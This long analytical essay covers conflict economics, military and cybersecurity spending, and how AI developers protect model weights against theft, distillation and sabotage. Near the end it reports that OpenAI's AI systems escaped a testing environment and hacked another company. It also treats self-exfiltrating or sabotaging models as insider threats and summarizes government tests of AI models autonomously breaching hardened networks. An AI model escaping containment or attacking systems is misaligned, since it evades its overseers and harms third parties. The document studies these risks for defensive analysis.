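Players who only want to maximize their own average earnings would show much the same higher spending on defense, so a fear of losing is not needed to explain it. Suppose each side has 100 units. An attacker who knew the defense would spend just enough to beat it, and a defender who knew the attack would match it, so in equilibrium both must spend unpredictably. The attacker is willing to vary its spending only if each extra unit of attack brings in one more unit on average. A defender who spends d units has 100 − d left to lose, so it must choose amounts around d with probability density 1/(100 − d). The probabilities add up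 to 1 when d reaches about 63 units, and neither side ever spends more than that.

The same calculation for the attacker gives average spending of about 37 units on defense and 26 on attack. The defender always spends something, whereas the attacker stays out 37% of the time. The attacker wins in 37% of all rounds, or 58% of those in which it attacks. On average the defender ends with 37 units and the attacker with 100. The defender spends more because the attacker can stay out at no cost, while the defender can't know when the attacker will do so.

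Both sides spend more than the equilibrium amount. When Reddmann added production, their spending fell close to that amount. Each player could invest part of its endowment in production, which paid off only if the investment reached a threshold that changed from round to round. Players attacked and defended as often as before, but with smaller amounts. Both sides earned more, and attackers gained more than defenders because defenders had to keep spending on defense and had less left to invest.

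Buying off the attacker worked less well. When defenders could give part of their endowment to the attacker before the contest, overall conflict spending fell. But in the rounds where defenders did give, they spent less on defense and attackers did not significantly reduce their attacks, so more attacks succeeded.

Reddmann notes that the 30% success rate resembles the rates for invasions, hostile takeovers and animals that hunt in groups. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since attackers outside the laboratory choose their targets and don't attack when they expect to fail.

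### Loss aversion and its rivals

*Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, 2018) offers a cleaner test of whether people fight harder to keep something than to gain it, because selfish players would spend the same in either case. Pairs of players competed for a fixed prize, and the treatments differed only in who started with it. In the gain treatment, neither player had a prize and the winner received one. In the loss treatment, both started with a prize and the loser gave it up. In the mixed treatment, an owner had to defend a prize against a challenger. The difference in money between winning and losing was the same in every treatment, so a player who cared only about average earnings would always bid a quarter of the prize's value, V.

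Loss aversion means giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. If λ is the weight on a loss, an owner treats a prize worth V as if it were worth λV. The table gives the equilibrium bids for a prize of 100.

| Player | Bid | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can gain a prize | V/4 | 25 | 25 |
| Challenger | λV/(1 + λ)² | 25 | 22 |
| Owner | λ²V/(1 + λ)² | 25 | 44 |
| Both can lose a prize | λV/4 | 25 | 50 |

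At λ = 2, the owner spends twice as much as the challenger and wins two times out of three.

The results supported part of this. Players who could lose a prize bid significantly more than players who could gain one. The other differences were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant. They included the difference between owners and challengers, the comparison closest to a defender facing an attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues needed a further model to explain the full pattern, one with both loss aversion and concern for the other player's payoff.

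Loss aversion can also reduce conflict spending. In Richard Cornes and Roger Hartley's model, people compare the outcome with the money they had at the start, so an unsuccessful bid counts as a loss and loss-averse players bid less. Kong (2008), in *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, measured people's loss aversion separately and found that the more loss-averse spent less in contests, although a later experiment by Dutcher and colleagues contradicted this. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what people take as their starting point. A manager may overprotect if they regard the security budget as already spent, or protect too little if they feel each expense as a loss.

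Reddmann suggests spite as another explanation for overspending. Players may want to do better than their opponent as well as to earn money. If a player would give up 20 cents to cost a rival a dollar, that player's equilibrium bid in a contest over a fixed prize is 20% higher, on either side. Spite can therefore explain why attackers and defenders both overspend, but not why owners would bid more than challengers.

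A constant level of spite also doesn't fit the production experiments well. In the benchmark production model with m = 1, the same willingness to pay for a rival's losses would raise arms from 50% of the endowment to 60%, but Durham and colleagues' players armed slightly less than the selfish prediction. Reddmann argues that production gives people another way to get ahead of their opponent, which would fit the larger gap in earnings between attackers and defenders when both could produce. That account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in these games.

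### From students to firms and states

These experiments test how people respond to a model's incentives, but not whether those incentives match the ones in real conflicts. Even if players behave as predicted at θ = 3.4, we need field data to estimate θ for a real network or border, and to learn whether the ratio form describes break-ins at all. In a laboratory, unlike in a war, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the order of moves, and keep everything else the same.

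The stakes in these experiments are small. Duffy and Kim's players earned an average of about $29 without an agent and $35 with one for a 75-minute session, and some of their mistakes cost only a few cents. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but the size of the stakes relative to people's wealth may also change how hard they fight. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019), players competed in groups of three for a prize of 180 tokens. The equilibrium bid was 40 tokens whatever the budget, but players bid 46 on average with a budget of 90 tokens, 70 with 180, and 46 again with 540.

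Baik and colleagues attribute the fall in bids at the largest budget to wealth, since winning matters less to someone who already has plenty. If overspending came only from careless choices, bids should have kept rising, because a larger budget leaves more room for error. To check the wealth explanation, they gave players with the middle budget an extra payment that they couldn't spend in the contest, and bids fell to about the level seen with the largest budget. Overspending by students at one budget is therefore a poor guide to overspending by a company or state whose wealth is larger or smaller relative to the prize.

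Firms and states also decide as groups. Reddmann reviews experiments on conflict between groups, in which each member would rather let the others pay for the fight. Leadership, communication and punishing members who don't contribute all reduce this free riding, and the groups then spend more on fighting each other. Since companies and governments have all three, experiments on individuals may understate how much organizations spend on conflict.

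Practice also affects the results, because players in most of these games face the same decision many times and learn the outcome immediately. When an agent set defense in Duffy and Kim's experiment, the number of predators averaged 2.8 over all thirty rounds but 0.6 over the last ten, because the agents took time to find the deterrence level. A developer may face a serious attack only a few times, and may not discover one for months. The early rounds may therefore be the better comparison for a developer's first decisions about security, although even in those rounds the players had a payoff table to consult.

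## What states and firms spend on arms and protection

In the benchmark model with m = 1, equal parties each put half their resources into arms. States put in far less. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. This was 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009 but only a twentieth of the benchmark. (Gross domestic product, or GDP, counts soldiers' pay and weapons as output, so it corresponds to a model's endowment and not to what remains after arming.)

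The United States spent 3.1% of its GDP on its military and China about 1.7%. Japan spent 1.4%, its highest share since 1958. The highest shares were Ukraine's 40%, Algeria's 8.8%, Israel's 7.8% and Russia's 7.5%. Only Ukraine, which is fighting an invasion, was near the benchmark, and its share rose by 5.6 percentage points in a year.

By SIPRI's figures, Russia's economy is about 12 times as large as Ukraine's. In the benchmark model, with endowments that unequal, the poorer side puts everything into arms and the richer side about 22%. The actual shares are much lower, but Ukraine's is about five times Russia's, close to the ratio in the model. One war can't confirm a model, though, and Ukraine would probably spend a larger share anyway because its survival is at stake. Ukraine's partners also gave or lent its government $52.2 billion in 2025, about a quarter of Ukraine's GDP. SIPRI counts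 military aid in the donor's spending, so Ukraine's figure excludes the weapons its allies donated.

### The wider costs of conflict

Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that economists pay too much attention to the costs of taxes and trade barriers and too little to the costs of conflict. Taxes and trade barriers discourage some worthwhile work and trade, and economists call the lost value a deadweight cost. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite estimates of this cost ranging from 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP for taxes and from 0.01% to 0.2% for trade barriers.

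World military spending alone is far above the estimated costs of trade barriers but only about equal to the highest estimate for taxes. The case that conflict costs much more therefore depends on what wars and crime destroy. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States $4 trillion to $6 trillion, or 1.25% to 2% of its GDP every year. One study of civil wars put the average loss at 9.1% of GDP, and another put it at 17.5% of GDP per person. In two regions of southern Italy, a surge in mafia activity reduced output per person by an estimated 16%. Across many countries over thirty years, Blomberg and Hess put the average cost of conflict at 8% of consumption. The cost was about half of consumption in many poor countries and usually below the average in rich ones.

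The evidence from these figures is strong for countries with recent wars and weaker for rich countries at peace. The figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Some places also recover. Twenty-five years after the United States bombed Vietnam, the most heavily bombed regions were no poorer than the others. Military spending may also prevent attacks that would have cost more, and a full comparison with taxes would subtract that benefit.

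### Why states arm so far below the benchmark

A model in Skaperdas and Vaidya's article makes it possible to test several explanations together. Two equal parties have a joint income, of which a share σ is secure. They settle the rest without fighting. Arms determine how they divide a fraction β of it, and they split the remainder evenly whatever their arms. As in the lobbying contest, each party pays for its own arms. If decisiveness can also vary, up to m = 1, each party spends this fraction of its income on arms:

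mβ(1 − σ) / 2

With m = 1, β = 1 and σ = 0, this equals the benchmark's 50%. The table shows what would reduce it to 2.5%.

| Explanation | m | β | σ | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Low decisiveness only | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Settlement only | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Secure property only | 1 | 1 | 95% | 2.5% |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.5% |

Low decisiveness can't be the whole explanation. At m = 0.05, a side that spent ten times as much as its rival would win only 53% of the time.

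Settlement does better only if the parties give little weight, β, to each other's arms when they divide the contested income. If war would destroy 20% of the contested income and the parties split the savings from avoiding it, β is 0.8 and each still spends 40% of its income on arms. A β of 0.05 divides the contested income almost equally, but a lightly armed party then has little protection against a rival that arms and attacks. In this model, a division that close to equal lasts only if war would destroy at least a third of the contested income. If war would destroy 20%, the lowest β that keeps the peace is 0.2, and each party then spends 10% of its income on arms.

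The evidence is strongest for secure property. If rivals can seize only a small part of what a country has, conflict should center on what is easy to seize, such as oil. Caselli and colleagues, cited by Skaperdas and Vaidya, found that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when one has oil very near the border as when neither has any. Dube and Vargas estimate that the 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14% in Colombia's average oil-producing municipality. Both results suggest that the benchmark is wrong to treat all output as equally exposed, though neither shows that 95% of income is secure.

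Facing the same opponent repeatedly could raise or lower spending on arms. Players in laboratory experiments fought less when they kept the same opponent, but in Powell's model two states that deal with each other forever must both stay armed. Algeria and Morocco have been at odds over Western Sahara for decades, and both increased their military spending in 2025. Algeria now spends a quarter of its government budget on the military.

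Law helps make property secure, so it explains part of σ and isn't a separate cause. Inside a country it replaces much private arming, but military budgets leave out its costs. California budgeted $14.75 billion for its prisons in 2023–24, about 65% of what it spent on higher education. Between states, Skaperdas and Vaidya credit the United Nations and postwar norms with limiting wars and forcible border changes, and they expect more arming as those norms erode. World military spending grew 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but only from 2.2% to 2.5% of output. Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for some of the growth, whether or not norms have weakened elsewhere.

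Most governments could also arm more if they wanted to. On average, military spending takes 6.9% of government budgets, compared with 63% in Ukraine.

The last row of the table seems the most plausible, because it needs no extreme values. But many other combinations give 2.5%, so we can't tell from spending figures how much each cause contributes. To find out, someone would have to estimate m from the outcomes of conflicts, or σ from what conquerors have kept.

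### What companies spend on cybersecurity

Information security is the best-documented form of protection for companies. *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), covers 1,350 organizations, mostly in critical sectors such as digital infrastructure. In 2023, security made up 9% of their information technology (IT) investment, up 1.9 percentage points in a year. The median security budget rose from €0.7 million to €1.4 million, while median IT spending was €15 million.

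ENISA surveyed 1,080 professionals for the next edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), and 83% of them were from large enterprises. The median security budget was €1.5 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*. ENISA asked respondents for all spending on hardware, software, staff, contractors and outsourcing, in a question that Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) print in a companion volume.

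In the models, the security share is a fraction of everything a party has, so it is usually much smaller than security's share of IT spending. If a company spends 5% of its revenue on IT and 9% of that on security, it spends less than half a percent of its revenue on security. For an AI developer the two measures would be closer, because computing and technical staff make up most of its costs.

Security's share of IT budgets can also fall while security spending grows. According to BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low*, an industry survey found that the share fell from 11.9% to 10.9% because companies were spending so much more on AI and cloud computing. Only 11% of security chiefs in the survey said they had enough staff, but this is weak evidence of underspending because few managers say their department has enough people.

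### The 37% rule

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) propose a limit on what a company should spend on security. They start from its expected loss, which is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage if it does. With an 80% chance of attack, a 50% chance of success and damage of $1 million, the expected loss is $400,000. The company should keep adding security until the last dollar spent reduces this loss by one dollar.

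The best amount to spend depends on how quickly security reduces the risk. Suppose that spending $100,000 would halve the company's expected loss of $400,000, and spending $200,000 would cut it to a third of the original. The company then does best by spending $100,000, or 25% of the original loss, which brings the total cost of security and breaches to $300,000. The total would be about $317,000 if it spent $50,000, and $310,000 if it spent $150,000.

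In another case, each added dollar removes the same fraction k of whatever risk remains. If X is the original expected loss, the best amount to spend, as a share of X, is

ln(kX) / (kX)

This expression peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when kX equals e, about 2.72. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two broad families of formulas. The best amount is often well below that limit.

They also found that protecting the most vulnerable information isn't always the best use of money. In one of their examples, security is worth buying only when an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it protection costs too much.

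The limit is a share of the expected loss, not of revenue or the IT budget. It applies to spending on top of the protection a company already has, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) keeps this interpretation. The model has a single threat, a single period and no fixed costs, and the company cares only about its average outcome. The model also counts only the company's own loss, not harm that a thief does to others with stolen information, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses. It is therefore a poor guide to protecting an AI model that a government regards as strategically important.

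Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their general conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't, by constructing cases that meet all the conditions and call for spending up to almost 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens when a fixed sum buys nearly complete protection. For example, if each dollar of security up to $90 removes about $1.11 of a $100 expected loss, it is worth spending the whole $90.

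*Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the rule to a much larger class of formulas. The rule holds whenever each added dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. That condition fails when an attacker has found several software flaws, because the last few repairs then remove most of the risk. If every flaw costs the same to repair, the defender should repair all of them or none, and repairing them all is worthwhile even if it costs nearly as much as the expected loss.

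### When the attacker responds

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company spends. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) replaced this fixed chance with an attacker who sees how vulnerable the system is and decides how many times to try. Each attempt has a cost, and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

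In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. Without further defense, an attempt has a 70% chance of success, and each $10,000 spent on defense cuts the remaining chance by 30%. A defender who expected exactly one attempt would expect to lose $70,000 without further defense and, following Gordon and Loeb, would spend about $25,700. The table shows the results when the attacker chooses the number of attempts, which can be fractional in the model.

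| Defense | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 92% | $91,700 |
| $25,700 | 3.6 | 70% | $95,300 |
| $55,900 | 0 | 0% | $55,900 |

A defender who follows the rule ends up worse off than with no added defense, because the attacker makes up for the lower chance of success by trying more often. Spending $55,900 reduces the chance of success per attempt to just under 10%, so an attempt costs the attacker more than its expected gain. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence. It plays the same role as the deterrence level in Grossman and Kim's models, and here it is 80% of the defender's expected loss from a single attempt.

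Ebel and Mitra conclude that the 37% rule usually recommends too little, and that a defender may reasonably spend nearly as much as a breach would cost. But the best level of spending can also drop suddenly to zero. With the numbers above, deterrence stops being worthwhile once the initial chance of success passes about 80%, or if attempts become cheap. At $1,000 per attempt, deterrence would cost about $119,000, more than the breach itself, so the defender does best to add no defense.

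These results assume that the defender knows what an attack costs and what the attacker would gain from it. A company that faces many small-time criminals who don't react to its defenses is closer to Gordon and Loeb's fixed threat, while one that a foreign intelligence service has singled out is closer to Ebel and Mitra's case.

### What budgets leave out

Military budgets rarely separate attack from defense. SIPRI's totals cover personnel, operations, equipment and research, and the same soldiers and aircraft can serve either purpose. South Korea's main program against North Korea combines missile defense with forces for a preemptive strike and for retaliation. Japan's arms purchases in 2025 were largely long-range weapons for strikes and counterstrikes. Researchers can therefore compare spending totals with models in which the same arms serve for both attack and defense, but they can't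 use the totals to estimate θ, which requires separate figures for each side's attack and defense.

Some of the spending is also secret or hard to classify. About 79% of Russia's national defense budget is listed under a heading for classified items, and Iran pays for parts of its missile and drone programs outside the official budget, often with oil revenue. NATO members have agreed to raise military and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, but up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to loosely defined "defence- and security-related spending," a category in which Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily.

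Even an accurate security budget doesn't show how safe a state or firm is. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that a society in which everyone kept their promises would have perfect security and no enforcement costs, while people in a violent one could spend heavily and still be unsafe. Similarly, a company that nobody wants to rob may report the same small security budget as one that has left itself open to thieves.

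## What AI developers protect, what it costs and what has been breached

A budget can't show how secure a company is, so evidence about AI developers must also come from their security measures, publicly known breaches, and tests of how easily an attacker can get in.

A developer's production depends mainly on computing power and research staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold per year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

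Developers' defenses include limits on who can use the model weights, computers with no outside connection, background checks on staff, and hardened data centers. An attacker can steal by copying, which leaves the owner with the original. A spy can copy the weights or the research methods behind them, and a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions through its public interface and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. An attacker can also commit sabotage by corrupting a training run or shutting down a data center. Most conflict models assume seizure, which here would mean carrying off the chips.

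### The five security levels

The scale that security specialists now use for AI developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

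| Level | Attackers to stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
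| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND focused on weights because they combine the results of all the expensive inputs. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's design, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model.

The weights take up terabytes, so a limit on how fast data can leave a system may protect them even after an intruder gets in. Copying 2 terabytes would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them very useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping thieves.

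Research methods are harder to contain, because an employee can give one away in a single conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to methods. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources, including employees who talk carelessly at conferences. The main remedy is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know everything. A developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods.

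Much of the protection at the higher levels comes from the layers in the table. If each layer stopped half of all attacks and the layers failed independently, two would stop 75% of attacks, four would stop 94%, and eight would stop 99.6%. Real layers often share a weakness, though, such as an administrator who has access to several of them.

RAND also warns that extra protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer that puts 20 units into its network and nothing into vetting staff has little protection against a bribed employee. The conflict models add all defense together into one number, D, so they overestimate how much protection a lopsided security budget provides.

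The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could do much to hinder a top-priority state operation. In effect, they disagreed widely about θ for the strongest attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND's scale also covers only theft, not attacks that corrupt a model or make it unavailable, so a developer at SL4 could still be easy to sabotage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of requirements for the highest level, is intended to cover both theft and sabotage.

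### What developers have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Those commitments do not cover attacks by the state agencies that SL4 and SL5 are meant to keep out. Other developers had made no public commitment on security. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

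Some developers tie their security to what their models can do. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, although RAND noted a year later that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. The approach fits the conflict models, in which a more valuable prize draws a heavier attack. But it deters attackers only if outsiders can tell whether the developer has kept its promise. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among the field's most important tasks.

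Thiergart and Tzfati's draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their participation doesn't commit either company to anything.

The task force starts with whatever takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. In the simplified models, a developer picks its defense once, but this plan is meant to let it increase its defense later, which is useful if the threat is still growing. The plan's weakness is that a developer could lose its weights during the six months, or before it noticed that it needed to start.

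### What higher security costs

RAND gives no prices for its security levels, but its descriptions show the burden on developers rising steeply. SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping systems running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical failure. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

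Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden of protecting research methods as minimal at the first two security levels and noticeable at the third. The top two levels would probably reshape how a company works by restricting travel, remote work and publication. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights, because protecting methods means covering people's conversations as well as files.

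The highest level may also limit how a developer uses its computing power. Under the draft SL5 standard, the weights stay in sealed-off areas, each within a single building, and large transfers between these areas must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between the sites once a day. If such training is infeasible, a developer that needs several sites for its largest training runs would have to train smaller models to meet the standard.

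Gekker and colleagues asked their experts which measures would be most cost-effective, but the experts gave scores rather than cost estimates. Standards for testing security with simulated attacks ranked second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. The paper's priorities include public money for security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out the benefit of such measures to others.

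None of this is enough to calculate a developer's security share. That would require the developer's spending on defense, its total resources, and an estimate of how much its security rules slow the rest of its work. The slowdown could easily matter more than the spending. If a developer spends 5% of its resources on security and the rules make the remaining staff and machines 10% less productive, it produces 85.5% of what it could have. It loses 14.5% of its potential output, nearly three times the 5% its accounts would show.

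Security spending in other industries gives a rough idea of the scale. ENISA found that European organizations put 9% of their information technology investment into security. If an AI developer added 9% to the price of a $4 billion cluster, it would spend $360 million on security. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

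### Theft, leaks and copying

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had earlier pointed to one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best at the time. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The two accounts are consistent if "theft" means a break-in and "leak" means someone with access shared the weights.

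The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and security officials told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states. If thieves had copied leading models ten times, and each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 35% chance that none had become public.

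Copying through public interfaces is better documented. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six AI firms based in China of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation comes from a rival government, so it deserves some caution. To know how much the copying mattered, we would also need to know how good the firms' models would have been without it.

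A developer with perfectly secure weights can still lose capabilities through the interface its customers use to query the model. It can limit how many questions each customer asks, which RAND lists among its SL3 measures, but the interface also brings in revenue, and strict limits turn away honest customers. Keeping the best model for internal use closes this route entirely. That becomes more attractive if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, more of a model's value comes from speeding up the developer's own research.

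OpenAI said that in July 2026 its AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The conflict models assume that an attacker weighs its gains against its losses. No company or state had done that here, so a threat of retaliation against OpenAI would not have prevented the attack.

Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of its developer's systems as a kind of insider threat. Many of the measures against foreign states also work against such an AI, so they are somewhat better value than they appear in a conflict model with only human rivals.

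### What AI attacks cost

If a state spent $1 billion attacking the hypothetical developer that has $360 million of defense, and the ratio form applied, 26% of the developer's work would be secure at θ = 1 and 78% at θ = 0.1. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but tests of AI models now provide some evidence about the attacker's side.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest network so far, which has stronger protections than an earlier one and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost.

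| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Only in April had a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real break-in in several ways. The network had automated protection but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. It was small, had no real users, and had one standard Windows protection turned off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with bigger budgets or a human guide.

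The absence of defenders probably matters most. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, GPT-6 Astra would have an 11% chance of going unnoticed for its 42.6 hours of work, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 45% chance of going unnoticed for its 15.4 hours. A faster attacker is therefore more dangerous as well as cheaper, at least against defenders who need time to react.

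The cost of a successful run fell by a factor of about 2.6 from one model to the next. If the cost of attack fell that much everywhere and defense did not improve, θ would rise by the same factor. In the simplified model with 100 units, a rise in θ from 0.1 to 0.26 would raise the deterrence level from 9 units to 20. That is a large change for a single model upgrade, but we can't infer from one simulated network how far costs have fallen elsewhere.

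At prices this low, it is also nearly impossible to deter attacks by making them unprofitable. If a stolen model were worth $1 billion to the thief and an attempt cost $168, the attempt would be profitable unless its chance of success was below about one in six million. A real operation against a developer would cost far more than a test run. But states have already paid for much of what they need, including trained staff and stocks of undisclosed software flaws, so fixed costs that would deter other thieves may not deter them. RAND points out that one more attack costs these states much less than the total suggests.

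The remaining deterrent is the risk of being caught and punished. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy first, ahead of every technical measure. As in Grossman's model of a divided territory, a state with something to lose is easier to deter, but only if the victim notices the theft and can show who did it.

AI models' hacking ability has also been growing quickly. AISI measures it partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was every eight months. At the newer rate, the length grows nearly sixfold per year instead of nearly threefold, and later models have beaten the projections.

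Attackers don't have to wait long for such models to become freely available. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders at hacking tasks. The lag has since shrunk to about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the length of the tasks the leaders can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model ten months behind can handle tasks 23% as long as theirs, and a model four months behind, 55% as long. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly.

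During that lag, defenders with access to the strongest models can use them before everyone else can. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes work to apply such models to the government's own cyber defense. Defenders can also use cheap attacks for practice. At $168 per run, a developer could test a network like AISI's every week for about $8,700 a year. The thorough search that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe would begin to favor defense only once the developer had fixed the flaws the tests found and was keeping up with those that new code introduces.

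AISI's runs measure only half of θ. The other half is how much a dollar spent on AI-assisted defense raises the cost of a successful attack. It would come closer to being measured if the test were repeated on the same network after defenders had spent a known amount protecting it, with a security team on duty.

### What stolen weights are worth

How much a thief will spend also depends on what the stolen weights are worth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that they could become less valuable. Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it. A thief gets the training for free but has to pay for the computing power, so stolen weights would be worth less if good answers depended more on computing power during use.

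Suppose training a model costs 100 and using it for a year also costs 100. Stealing the weights saves a thief half the total. If developers improve the model by spending 100 times as much on each use and leave training unchanged, the theft saves only about 1%. In Ord's scenario, training would stay at roughly its 2023 scale while the computing used to run the model grew a hundredfold.

That premise looks weaker now that single training runs are on course to cost more than $1 billion. The conclusion also depends on the thief's plans. Ord considers a thief who wants to run the model on the scale of a leading AI company. A criminal group might need it for only a few jobs, and a cost of $168 for a run like GPT-6.2 Astra's would hardly deter it. A thief could also remove the safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, leaving the model much like the ones AISI tested.

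A state that wanted to automate AI research with a stolen model would need far more computing power. Ord's argument applies better to this case, although a state with large data centers of its own could still use the model this way. For a state without them, obtaining a $4 billion cluster would be harder than stealing the model.

Stolen weights also lose value as training gets cheaper. Ord estimates that the cost of matching a given model falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $250 million to match after one year and about $63 million after two. Security that delays a theft by a year therefore removes three-quarters of what the thief would have saved on training. For the same reason, *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model.

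Stolen methods may hold their value better, because a thief can apply them to every model it trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly tripled what the same computing power could achieve. A rival whose methods were a year behind could therefore get about three times as much from its existing chips by stealing all the newer methods, and it wouldn't need to move terabytes of data out of the building to do so.

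## Models and proposals for dividing resources in an AI race

A developer that fears theft can harden its systems or try to advance so fast that anything stolen is soon out of date. Most formal models of AI races omit this choice. In these models, racers choose how fast to develop AI or how much care to take, and each racer keeps whatever it develops.

### Choosing safety

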